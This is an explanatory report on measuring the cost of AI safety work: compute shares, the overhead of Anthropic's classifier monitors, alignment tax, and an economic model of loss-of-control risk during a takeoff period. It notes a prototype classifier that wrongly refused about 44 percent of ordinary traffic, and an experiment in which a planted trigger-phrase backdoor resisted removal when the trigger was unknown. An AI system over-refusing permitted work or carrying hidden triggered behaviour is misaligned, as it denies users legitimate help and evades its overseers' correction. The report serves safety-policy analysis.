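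Counting published papers is a poor way to estimate cost. It gives the same weight to a paper that needed a few hours on a single accelerator and one that needed a model trained from scratch. Companies also keep some of their safety work private, especially on security, where publication could help attackers. A developer that stopped publishing would appear to have cut its safety research even if it had doubled the budget. Whoever counts the papers also still has to decide which ones are about safety.

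### Why a share is not a cost

Even a perfectly measured share would describe how a developer divided its resources during only one period. A single week can easily be unrepresentative because some safety work, such as testing before a release, comes in bursts. Suppose a developer uses 4 percent of its research compute for safety in 40 weeks of the year and 14 percent in the other 12 (invented figures). The yearly average would be 6.3 percent, but measuring any single week would give either 4 or 14 percent.

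Safety's share of compute can also rise when safety work does not. If safety uses 6 of every 100 accelerator-hours and the developer pauses a training run that was using 40, safety's share of the remaining 60 is 10 percent. The share also leaves out most of the cost of the pause. Such a pause is realistic. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's public filing, the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The earlier draft had called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary to stay competitive. If that is right, a delay of a few weeks could cost Anthropic more than a year of safety compute does.

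The share of compute a developer spends on safety can't show what a particular rule costs, because it doesn't show what the developer would spend without the rule. A requirement to spend 6 percent of research compute on safety would cost almost nothing for a developer that already spends that much and intends to continue. A developer that spends 1 percent would have to move another 5 percent of its research compute to safety.

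The share is an average, but a decision to do more safety work depends on the cost of the next unit. Anthropic's accounts suggest that the next unit costs more than the average. The company spent $5 billion on the more expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter, according to CNN Chile. That was about half of its compute bill for the quarter. If an additional safety experiment requires renting more short-term capacity, its compute is billed at the short-term price, which is higher than the average across all contracts.

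Each additional hour of compute may also add less safety than the last. In the illustration by Jensen and colleagues, safety grows with the square root of compute, so doubling the odds of avoiding a disaster takes four times the compute. If total research compute stayed the same, a safety share of 6 percent would have to rise to 24 percent. Anthropic's figures can't be used to test the square-root assumption because they record the compute used for safety research but not how much safer the models became.

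## How much does one more safeguard cost in speed and performance?

A developer can measure a safeguard's drawbacks and its effectiveness in one experiment, by running the same system with and without it. The measured drawbacks, called the safety tax, include losses that don't appear in a budget, such as slower answers.

### Running the comparison

A fair comparison takes four steps:

1. Choose the baseline. To price one more safeguard, keep all the existing safeguards in both versions. Comparing the full system with an unprotected model gives the cost of every safeguard at once.
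2. Set a safety target, such as harmful answers to at most 1 percent of a fixed set of dangerous questions.
3. Adjust the new safeguard until the system just meets the target.
4. Give both versions the same sample of ordinary requests and record the differences.

| What to record | How to measure it | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Extra inference compute | Cost per request, with and without the safeguard | Quoting a percentage without saying what it is a percentage of |
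| Delay | Time to the first word and to the full answer, for typical and for slow requests | Assuming that delay rises in step with compute; a filter that reads along as the model writes delays users less than one that waits for the end |
| Wrongly refused requests | Refusals of harmless requests, minus those in the baseline | Averaging over all users when most of the refusals hit a few, such as chemists |
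| Lost capability | Scores on the same tests | Treating random variation as a loss |

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) recommends that a safety target cap refusals and lost capability as well as harmful answers, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem with a prototype described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The company had prioritized robustness, and the prototype refused about 44 percent of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version with the same rules refused about 1.7 percent and also let fewer harmful answers through in a test, though outside testers had not specifically tried to break it.

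### The overhead of Anthropic's classifiers

The classifiers are smaller models that screen requests and answers for signs of harm. In a later test in the same paper, Anthropic fine-tuned two of them from Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. The system blocked 95 percent of the prompts designed to extract harmful answers, up from 14 percent without the classifiers.

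The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of inference. Anthropic estimated this from the cost of each token (a word or part of a word) and assumed efficient software, so a less efficient system would cost more. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

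*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares a 2025-type system with three newer ones. Outside testers looked for serious flaws in each.

| System | Compute (2025 type = 100) | Serious flaws found | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 type: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
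| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 percent in the second column is the final version's compute as a share of the old classifiers' compute, not an increase in the cost of running the model. If the old classifiers added 23.7 percent to that cost, as in the earlier paper, the final version would add about 0.8 percent. This is only a rough estimate, since the two papers used different classifiers and guarded different models.

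Most of the saving came from thoroughly checking only a fraction of the traffic. In the two-stage system, a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10 percent to a second classifier that uses roughly three times as much compute. The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to signals that the guarded model already computes as it generates text. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

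The newer systems seem to be both cheaper and safer, which would mean that the tax fell at any given level of safety. The evidence that they are cheaper is much stronger than the evidence that they are safer. Only one flaw was found in the final version, so given ordinary statistical error, the true rate could be as high as about 0.028 per thousand queries, which is above the 0.019 measured for the 2025-type system.

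None of these percentages includes the one-off cost of building and testing a safeguard. For the 2025 prototype, Anthropic paid outside testers $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours. That is about $20 an hour, surely less than skilled testers' time is worth, because the company paid mainly for successful attempts. An essay on *safety tax functions*, which treats the tax as varying with a technology's capability, explicitly combines upfront research with the marginal cost of implementation, although the research cost per request shrinks as traffic grows.

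### Lost capability

A filter leaves the model itself alone. Safety training changes the model, so it can also make the model worse at other things. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as

tax = Φ(θ_pre; D) − Φ(θ_safe; D)

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests D, θ_pre is the model before safety training and θ_safe is the model after it. A positive number is a loss and a negative number is a gain. For one more safeguard, θ_pre should be the model with its existing safety training. The formula contains no measure of safety, so the analyst has to report the safety level next to it.

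In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured such a tax by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1 percent of one model's training text consisted of extra synthetic documents that describe AI systems behaving well when the stakes are high. That model chose a bad action over a good one 9 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a model trained on ordinary text. After both models received the same further training to become assistants, the one with the extra documents averaged 45 percent on seven capability tests, while the ordinary one averaged 49 percent.

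Adding the documents throughout training, rather than only at the very end, reduced how often the model chose the bad action from 15.2 to 13.2 percent. It also increased the capability loss from 2 points to 4 and required about 4.5 billion more tokens of training.

Differences this small could be due to chance, because Tice and colleagues trained each version only once. The effect also varied widely between tests. In the full version, the score for everyday physical reasoning fell from 66 to 55 percent, while the score for following instructions stayed at 62. Repeating the experiment would show how much of the difference is chance, but each training run took about 20,000 accelerator-hours. Five runs of each of two versions would cost $600,000 at a hypothetical price of $3 an hour. Frontier models are far larger, so repeating the experiment on them would cost more.

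Many comparisons have the same weakness. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16 percent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. It also cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models score too close together for small gaps to mean much. Saturation can also hide a performance loss from a safeguard, because a model can lose some ability and still get the same score on a test that is too easy.

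Some safety training reduces capability little or not at all. When Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from the training text instead of adding documents, bad choices fell from 45 to 31 percent and the average capability score was 1 point lower. Canale cites an older study in which training on human feedback lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion.

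Finding the text to remove also takes work. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls getting good labels at scale a critical challenge for this approach, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) leaves open whether filtering stays effective and affordable at frontier scale. Testing only a model's capability would not measure this work.

The tax also depends on the training method. Sun and colleagues think part of it arises because safety training overwrites things the model needs for other skills. Before applying each training update, their method removes the part that would damage performance on a small sample of general tasks. On a model with 7 billion parameters, this raised the average gain across their tests from 34 to 43 percent. That average combines safety with general ability, so it shows a better trade-off but not the size of the tax. The method also uses some extra training compute,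 which belongs in the cost estimate.

### Alignment burden

A loss of two test points is hard to compare with the use of 10,000 accelerator-hours. In October 2026, Canale proposed a more general measure, the alignment burden. It is the amount of a specified resource that a given method needs to bring a model of a given capability from a specified starting point to a specified safety target. The resource can be the number of failures developers must find and fix, the data or compute required, or the capability lost in the process.

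Canale suggests converting lost capability into the training compute it is worth, using a curve that shows how scores rise with training compute in the same family of models. If the score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in compute, a loss of d points gives

equivalent compute = actual compute × 10^(−d/b)

If b is 10 and a safeguard lowers the score by 1 point (both numbers are invented), the safeguarded model performs like an unsafeguarded one trained with 79 percent of the compute. If the training run cost $200 million, the loss is worth about $41 million. Recovering the point through more training would take 26 percent more compute, or about $52 million, so anyone giving an estimate should specify which of the two figures they are reporting.

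The conversion magnifies errors in the scores. If the true loss in this example could be anywhere from 0 to 2 points, the equivalent compute ranges from zero to 37 percent of the training run. The result also depends on which tests make up the score, because customers may care a little or a lot about the skill that got worse.

Canale's own measurements use the compute needed to reach a target. The first is a reanalysis of public data on small text classifiers, which were trained until an attack succeeded at most 10 percent of the time, with accuracy within 2 points of its starting value. The compute required grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. Since the compute for the original training grew in proportion to N, safety training fell from about 0.3 percent of that compute for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest. The smaller models had a different training schedule,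 which probably exaggerates this fall.

In the second study, Canale corrected several faults in openly available language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size, while the compute needed to correct risky stated preferences grew as N^0.48, where N is the number of parameters. Towards the largest models, both seemed to grow faster, perhaps in proportion to N, so it would be unwise to conclude that safety takes relatively less compute at the frontier.

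These figures cover only the training that corrects a fault. They exclude the cost of finding the fault and the cost of evaluation, which took 45 to 71 percent of the computing time for models with 3 billion parameters or more. Finding the fault can matter most. Canale also planted a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. When the developer knew the phrase, 128 to 256 training examples removed the behaviour. When the developer didn't know it, 4,096 examples failed to do so at four of the five model sizes, so the study could give only a lower bound for the cost.

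### A marginal cost curve

Measuring the same system at several safety levels gives a marginal cost curve. In this example, all the numbers are invented:

| Risk reduction | Total cost (% of compute) | Average cost per point | Cost of each added point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 87.5% | 14 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

A 75 percent reduction takes 6 percent of compute, an average of 0.08 percent per point. But the last 25 points take 4 percent of compute, or 0.16 percent each, twice the average.

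The choice of unit affects how steep the curve looks. Each row of the table halves the remaining risk. The share of compute needed per added point quadruples from row to row, while the share needed for another halving only doubles, from 2 to 4 to 8 percent. Anyone comparing two curves should check that they use the same unit.

The benefit of one more safeguard depends on which ones are already in place, so it is also a mistake to build the curve by adding up safeguards that were tested separately. Two safeguards that each halve the risk reduce it by 75 percent together if their errors are independent, so the second adds 25 points. If the second mostly catches what the first already caught, it might add only 10 points, and at 4 percent of compute, each point would take 0.4 percent instead of 0.16 percent. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier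 were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked best.

A curve also goes out of date when a more efficient safeguard appears. On the measured rates, moving from Anthropic's 2025-type system to the single classifier cut serious flaws by about half for 50 percent more classifier compute. The two-stage system then reached the same flaw rate with less than a fifth of the single classifier's compute. A curve drawn before the two-stage system existed would now overstate the compute needed to halve the flaws. The curve should therefore be dated and include only the known method that uses the least compute to reach each safety level. Converting its percentages into money also requires a value for the compute used, and a developer may lose sales if its rivals skip the safeguard.

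### Can costly safeguards be confined to a few tasks?

The forum post *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* argues that a developer could afford very expensive safeguards by applying them only to the small share of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. A safeguard that makes a task cost 100 times as much, applied to 0.1 percent of actions, would add only about 10 percent to the total. The general formula is

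overhead = c + f(m − 1)

where c is the cost of sorting tasks as a share of the original compute bill, f is the share of tasks that get the costly treatment and m is the cost of a treated task as a multiple of an untreated one. With f at 1 percent and m at 11, the second term is 0.01 × 10, or 10 percent.

The post leaves out c, the compute used for sorting, which can be the larger part of the total because the sorter has to check all the traffic. In Anthropic's two-stage system, the first stage used about 77 percent of the system's compute, and only a tenth of the traffic reached the second stage. Probes have greatly reduced the compute needed for sorting, at least for dangers that a probe can recognise.

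Sorting errors are harder to deal with. Suppose that one task in 1,000 is risky, that all risky tasks are equally dangerous, that m is 11 and that the safeguard removes 95 percent of the risk in the tasks it treats. These numbers and the ones in the table are invented:

| Sorter | Risky tasks caught | Harmless tasks treated | f | Overhead without c | Total risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
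| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.1% | 1% | 95% |
| Narrow | 90% | 1% | 1.1% | 11% | 85.5% |
| Wide | 99% | 5% | 5.1% | 51% | 94% |

The narrow sorter adds about eleven times as much compute as the perfect one because more than 90 percent of the tasks it selects are harmless. Even a flawless treatment would not reduce the risk from tasks the sorter misses. Selecting more tasks removes another 8.5 points of risk but takes 40 percent more compute, or 4.7 percent per point, compared with an average of 0.13 percent per point for the narrow sorter.

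Anthropic's final classifier system gives a real value for f. Its probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system refused 0.05 percent, so the second stage cleared about 99 percent of the traffic it received. Sending this much traffic to the second stage is practical because that stage is cheap to run. If every exchange the probe selected went to a treatment costing 100 times as much as an ordinary exchange, the overhead would be more than 500 percent. If only the exchanges that both stages flagged went there, the overhead would be about 5 percent plus the cost of sorting. The claim that expensive safeguards can be limited to a few tasks is therefore plausible where a series of cheap checks can detect the danger, as with questions about chemical weapons.

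This argument is less convincing for AI agents that do long tasks. In the formula, f is a share of compute, and risky tasks can make up a much smaller share of all tasks than of compute. If the riskiest 1 percent of tasks use 10 percent of the compute (an invented figure), the overhead at m = 11 is 100 percent instead of 10. The post names the development of frontier models as an obvious candidate for the compute-intensive treatment, but that work uses a large part of a developer's compute, so the developer would have to select particular steps, such as changes to the code that trains the next model.

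The risk may not be concentrated enough either. If harm came from many small errors in ordinary code, the most dangerous-looking 1 percent of tasks might carry only 40 percent of the risk (again an invented figure), so treating those tasks could remove at most that much. The post describes this as possible but not expected, and it gives no measurements. How concentrated the risk is probably depends on the kind of harm.

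A developer can also reduce f by redesigning the work, much as companies let only a few trusted employees make payments and require everyone else to send a request. If only a few closely guarded agents can change the training code, the permission system sorts actions using almost no compute. The other agents then have to wait for approval, and that delay offsets some of the savings.

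## What is given up when compute goes to safety?

To price a safeguard that uses 4 percent of a developer's compute, an analyst must decide what that compute is worth. The analyst can value it at the rent the accelerators would fetch, the revenue they would have earned from customers, or the research progress they would have produced. These values can differ by a factor of ten for the same accelerator-hours, so choosing between them often matters more than counting the hours precisely.

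### Rental and futures prices

Rent is the easiest of these values to look up. Companies known as neoclouds build data centres and rent out AI chips by the hour, and several firms compile the prices into indexes. One of these firms, Silicon Data, tracks hourly rents for two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200. According to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, it has around 100 data sources. The futures exchange operator CME Group (2026) describes sharp swings in rental prices, so an estimate should give the date of the index value it quotes.

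An index price can still be wrong for a particular developer. The AI publication Transformer reports that Silicon Data found the performance of rented Nvidia chips varies by as much as 38 percent. If two machines each rent for a hypothetical $3 an hour but one does 38 percent less work, renting the slower one is equivalent to paying $4.84 an hour for the faster one. Transformer also points out that an index built on neocloud prices misses the private deals of the biggest AI companies, including the frontier developers. Sellers may also distort the index, for instance by reporting a high price per chip while quietly discounting storage for the same customer.

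Futures contracts would add prices for later dates. Each of CME Group's planned contracts covers a month's rent of one chip, or about 730 hours. At a hypothetical $3 an hour, that is about $2,200. The buyer agrees on a price now and receives the difference in cash if the index is higher when the contract expires. An analyst could use these prices to cost a safety programme that starts next year. They are not pure forecasts, though, because a buyer may pay extra to avoid the risk of a price rise.

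Buying compute futures does not lower the opportunity cost of using compute for safety. If a developer locks in a price of $3 per accelerator-hour and the index rises to $5 (invented prices), the contract pays it $2 for each hour, so its net bill is $3. But the developer receives the $2 however it uses the accelerators, and it could have rented out an hour spent on testing for $5, so the opportunity cost of that hour is $5.

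US regulators had not approved any of the exchanges' planned compute futures by early December 2026. CME Group announced its project in May, promising a launch within the year, and later set the date at 5 October. The Information's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, would not come in time. Bautzer's (2026) *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* reports that CME Group's head, Terry Duffy, had already questioned the long review because the prediction market Kalshi offered a similar product. CME Group's rival Intercontinental Exchange is also waiting to list contracts, based on an index from the startup Ornn.

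*CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the regulator asked for public comments and received more than 100. Newcomer thinks the biggest open question is whether compute is standardised, interchangeable and widely traded enough for futures.

Compute futures were listed in Europe before the US. On 3 December, Perpetuals.com announced that a trading venue authorised in Cyprus had listed them for professional traders. Its press release, *Perpetuals Technology Powers First Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue*, also gives 8 January 2027 as the end of the US review period for CME Group's contracts, but contains no prices or trading volumes. A few unusual trades can move the price in a new market with little trading, so for now an analyst will probably learn more from rental quotes.

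### Lost customer revenue

If safety work displaces paying customers, the developer loses what they would have paid. Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve paying customers:

16.29 ÷ 2.38 ≈ 6.8

Each dollar of serving compute therefore brought in about $6.80 on average. Anthropic's safety research may have used $360 million of compute over the same months. At this ratio, the cost in forgone revenue would be about $2.5 billion.

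That is very likely too high, because the average covers all customers, while a small cut in capacity affects only some of them. A developer could cut capacity for free users first, who bring in no immediate revenue, or for subscribers, who may keep paying even if they reach a usage limit sooner. It could also run tests at night, when fewer customers are waiting. Losing a large business contract would be much more expensive, especially if the customer never came back.

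A developer with less to sell can also raise its prices. In that case, the loss depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1 percent:

marginal revenue = average revenue × (1 − 1/elasticity)

Gan cites research that found short-run elasticities just above one for language-model tokens. The elasticities in this table are illustrative:

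| How the developer cuts its service | Revenue lost per dollar of serving compute |
|---|---|
| Raises prices, elasticity 1.1 | $0.62 |
| Raises prices, elasticity 2 | $3.42 |
| Raises prices, elasticity 5 | $5.48 |
| Keeps prices fixed and turns away customers at random | $6.84 |

The figure in the top row is very unlikely to be right over a developer's planning horizon, because no developer would keep buying compute that earned back only 62 cents on the dollar. A single developer's customers can switch to its rivals, so their demand is probably more elastic than demand for tokens in general. The developer may also be keeping prices low to grow.

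The analyst should subtract from the lost revenue any costs that disappear with the lost sales, such as payment fees and customer support, but not the cost of the compute, which the developer still pays for. Where possible, the analyst should also use revenue per accelerator-hour rather than per dollar of compute, because a dollar spent on expensive short-term capacity buys fewer hours and so earns less revenue than average.

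### Delayed research

When safety work displaces capability research, the next model arrives later. As in the earlier testing example, an analyst can estimate the cost of that delay by multiplying its length in months by the profit lost per month. To use invented figures, if taking one percentage point of total compute from research delays a model by 0.1 months, and each month of delay loses $2 billion in profit, the cost is $200 million. Both inputs are hard to estimate. The developer can measure how much its experiments slow down with less compute, but it has to guess what a model that does not exist yet will earn.

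A developer's choices can suggest how much it values research compute. Gan notes that Anthropic, which has more demand than compute, describes itself in its filing as "first and foremost a research lab". If the company could sell more inference but keeps the compute for research, it presumably values an hour of that compute at no less than the marginal revenue it would earn from customers.

This inference assumes that Anthropic can move accelerators freely between the two uses. The company manages its compute as one shared pool, but it warns in its filing that some leased or dedicated infrastructure could prove poorly suited to its needs. The value also includes staying ahead of rivals, and much of that gain comes at their expense. A delay in capability research could even benefit society if it leaves more time to make the next model safe.

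### Which value to use

A developer that needs an hour of compute for safety will normally get it in the least costly way available: renting a replacement hour, serving fewer customers, or slowing its research. The value of the hour is the cost of that option. Economists call this the shadow price, the value of one more unit of something scarce.

| Situation | Value of a displaced hour |
|---|---|
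| The accelerators would have been idle | Close to zero, mainly electricity |
| The developer can rent replacements immediately | Short-term rental price |
| The measure starts later, and there is time to order more capacity | Expected contract price; a futures price is a guide for the nearer dates |
| No replacement is available, and customers give up the hour | Marginal revenue lost, minus costs avoided |
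| No replacement is available, and capability research gives up the hour | Value of the resulting delay |

The table does not include prices from existing contracts. Gan reports that, according to the filing, most of Anthropic's compute comes from multi-year commitments made well before deployment. The company must pay for the accelerators however it uses them. The contract price stays fixed, but an accelerator-hour can be worth almost nothing if demand disappoints, or several times that price if demand surges.

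The cost therefore depends on how much notice the regulator gives. Suppose a rule requires a million accelerator-hours. In this invented example, an hour costs $2 under contract or $4 to rent at short notice, and the developer loses $10 for each marginal hour it diverts from customers. If the developer has enough notice to order capacity, the rule costs $2 million. If the rule starts next month, it costs $4 million if short-term capacity is available and $10 million if it isn't.

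When demand for compute exceeds supply, the listed rent is only a lower bound on the cost of using an hour for safety, unless the developer can get more hours at that price. Anthropic rented a great deal of short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, so the short-term price is a reasonable starting point for costing a small safety programme there. It would be a worse guide to the cost of a rule covering every large developer, because they would all look for replacement hours at once and push up the rent.

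### Gan's model

In a November 2026 working paper, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures the cost of both sources of safety compute in services that customers lose, without putting a price on either use. He considers an 18-month "takeoff period", from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. Total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the developer gives 50 percent of it to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

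Write x, s and i for these three shares, which always add up to one. Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, at the pace

pace = φ(F) × √(xK)

where K is total compute and φ(F) is the productivity of research, which grows tenfold over the period because better models do research faster. The square root means that halving the research share reduces the pace to 71 percent, not to half. It would delay the end of the period by 4.1 months. With constant compute, the delay would be 7.5 months, but here the slower developer reaches the later stages when compute is more plentiful.

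Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which grows each month by

σ × [½ + ½ × √(s/0.05)]

Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because the developer learns from models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The constant σ is 0.086, so a month of work at the 5 percent share lowers all later danger by about 8 percent.

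The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its probability per month, called the hazard, is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

h(F) is the risk of living with a model of capability F for a month, and k(F) is the risk of each step to a stronger one. Slower research prolongs exposure to the monthly risk and leaves the per-step risk unchanged, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to grow. Over the whole period, these risks add up to a total hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75 percent.

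The 75 percent is a judgment from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set σ so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability to 40 percent, which is also a judgment from that example. The full-speed compute shares are assumptions too, and Gan describes his numbers as a conditional scenario.

Finally, Gan measures what customers lose. He sets the value of their services proportional to the square root of the product of model quality and the compute they receive, so the first units of compute are worth more to them than later ones. The regulator may impose losses up to a fixed limit, which in the main case is 11.5 percent of what customers would have received during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months of average service. It also may not delay any stage of capability by more than 12 months.

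If customers alone pay and the shares stay constant, the budget determines how much compute they keep:

√(i/0.45) = 1 − 0.115, so i = 0.352

The share of compute used to serve customers falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, while safety research rises from 5 to 14.8 percent and capability research stays at 50 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

### The cost of one more point

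Starting from this allocation, Gan compares two ways to give safety research another percentage point of compute. One is to take it from customers, who then lose half the average value of a point of their compute. The loss is half the average because value grows with the square root of compute in this model. This is the same gap between average and marginal value as in the revenue calculation.

If the percentage point of compute comes from capability research, the takeoff period ends 0.11 months (a little over three days) later, so customers wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for more compute, because the half used for capability research is freed only when the period ends. How much this second delay matters depends on whether the freed accelerators can serve customers.

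| Source of the extra point | Hazard removed | Services lost (index units) | Hazard removed per unit of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if all the freed compute can later serve customers | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if none of it can | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking the extra percentage point of compute from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than taking it from customers, because safety knowledge has more time to build up before each stage of capability. Research is therefore the better source as long as taking the point from it costs less than 0.49 units, which is 1.25 times the cost of taking it from customers. The cost reaches that level when customers receive 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff period. If all the freed compute could serve customers, they would receive 95 percent, and the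 point should come from them. If none of it could, they would stay at 45 percent, and the point should come from research.

Moving an extra point of compute from customers to safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 1.4 percentage points, and moving one from research lowers it by about 1.8.

### What changes the answer

The 63.5 percent threshold depends heavily on some of the assumptions. It could be as low as 45 percent if customers can use none of the freed compute, or as high as 95 percent if they can use all of it. Capability research is the cheaper source of compute above the threshold, and customers are the cheaper source below it.

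| Change to the main case | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65 percent of compute instead of 50 | 97.4% |
| Research pace grows with compute to the power 0.3 instead of 0.5 | 98.2% |
| Research pace grows in proportion to compute | 41.1% |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, instead of half | 116.0% |
| Value of services grows with the power 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 239.9% |
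| Value of services grows with the power 0.75 | 42.9% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Budget of lost services is 34.5 percent instead of 11.5 | 106.5% |
| Takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 60.9% |

Most of these changes affect how much is lost by taking compute from one of the two sources, capability research or customers. Giving up a percentage point of research compute causes little delay if the developer's research share is large or its research responds only weakly to compute. When most safety learning needs no dedicated compute, giving safety more compute adds little, but slowing capability research still gives the learning more time. A larger safety budget leaves customers with less compute, so each further point taken from them does more harm.

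The hardest assumption to defend is the square root used for the value of services, which corresponds to a price elasticity of 2. The short-run elasticities just above one that Gan cites imply a much lower exponent, which would make capability research the cheaper source of compute however much customers could use. He warns that demand may respond more strongly to price over longer periods, and that the square root is a choice rather than an estimate.

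Gan applies the rule to Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. In the model, the extra compute for safety should always come from capability research once that research's share exceeds 64 percent, so he concludes that Anthropic should fund more safety by slowing capability research.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the 73 percent also includes free users, internal use and safety work. Removing the highest estimate for free access leaves about 66 percent, and then removing the 6 percent of research compute that went to safety leaves about 62 percent. Removing internal use would lower the figure further. Anthropic's research share is too close to the threshold to tell from its published accounts which side it is on. Other estimates that Gan cites also fall on both sides,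 with OpenAI spending about three-quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025.

### Early safety work and larger sacrifices

The developer can get more safety from the same budget by doing more of the work early. With constant shares of compute, the 11.5 percent budget reduces the probability of catastrophe to 57.7 percent. If the shares can change once, the probability falls to 52.1 percent. Safety research then gets 25.8 percent of compute for the first 30 percent of the capability range and 5 percent after that. With twelve stages, the probability falls to 51.0 percent, the lowest that Gan found with customers paying for everything. In that case, safety research starts with more than a third of compute and falls to 5 percent by halfway through the capability range.

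Knowledge gained early reduces more of the danger, because some of the danger has already passed by the time later knowledge arrives. Customers also lose less from an early cut, because models are weaker then and the developer has less compute to offer them. In the main case, the output of safety research depends on its share of compute and not on the number of accelerators, so adding accelerators doesn't make it more productive. If it did, there would be less reason to start early. Gan calculates that the pattern could reverse only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the period.

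A developer may also be unable to spend a third of its compute on useful safety work in the first month. Researchers have to design the experiments, and some of the AI systems they need to study don't exist yet. The model doesn't include this limit, so the gain from starting early is probably smaller in practice.

Gan's results for larger budgets give a rough marginal cost curve. The last two columns come from dividing each addition to the budget by the percentage points of risk that it removes:

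| Budget of lost services | Probability of catastrophe, only customers pay | Probability if research may also pay | Extra services lost per point of risk, only customers pay | Same, if research may also pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | – | – |
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

These figures assume that there are twelve stages and that customers can use all the compute freed at the end. Each of the first 24 points of risk reduction takes half a percent of services. Beyond the second budget, each point takes nearly twelve times as much if only customers give up compute, and about half of that if capability research gives up some too. At a small budget, whether research can contribute makes little difference.

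If the full-speed probability is 25 percent instead of 75, the 11.5 percent budget lowers it to 14 percent. Each point of risk reduction then requires giving up about twice as much, but the 63.5 percent threshold does not change. The assumed risk therefore affects the size of the benefit much more than it affects the comparison between the two sources.

All these results also assume that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In a variant where it continues, a constant plan with the same budget leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent. Continuing danger has little effect on which source requires giving up less, but it would make the fall from 75 to 51 percent largely irrelevant.

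### From the model to a real cost estimate

Gan models one regulated developer and represents its rivals as a 12-month deadline, so they never react to what it does. The developer has no profit motive and fully obeys the regulator, which can see how the developer uses every unit of compute. Real auditors would have to tell safety research from capability research. Gan also tests what happens when the two overlap, so that safety work makes models more capable. At the 11.5 percent budget, not knowing whether this overlap exists raises risk by up to 5.9 percentage points if the freed compute can serve customers. Without the overlap, uncertainty about how productive safety research is adds at most 0.15 points.

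The paper has not been peer reviewed. Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude, under his direction, derived and checked the algebra and wrote the calibration and simulation code, and that he checked all of it himself. Anyone can reproduce the three ratios (0.084, 0.062 and 0.111) by dividing the paper's hazard and service figures, but this checks only the last step of the arithmetic, not the code behind those figures. A regulator should therefore have someone rebuild the model independently before relying on it.

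The model has no money prices, so its budget must be converted to dollars before it can be used in a cost estimate. Reducing the customers' share from 45 to 35.2 percent cuts their compute by 22 percent. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, that would have been about $0.5 billion of serving compute. At the average of $6.80 in revenue per dollar of serving compute, the lost revenue would be about $3.5 billion. If revenue instead fell in line with the value of services, as it does at an elasticity of 2, the loss would be 11.5 percent of the $16.29 billion in revenue, or about $1.9 billion.

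## When does the price of a compute allowance reveal the cost of safety?

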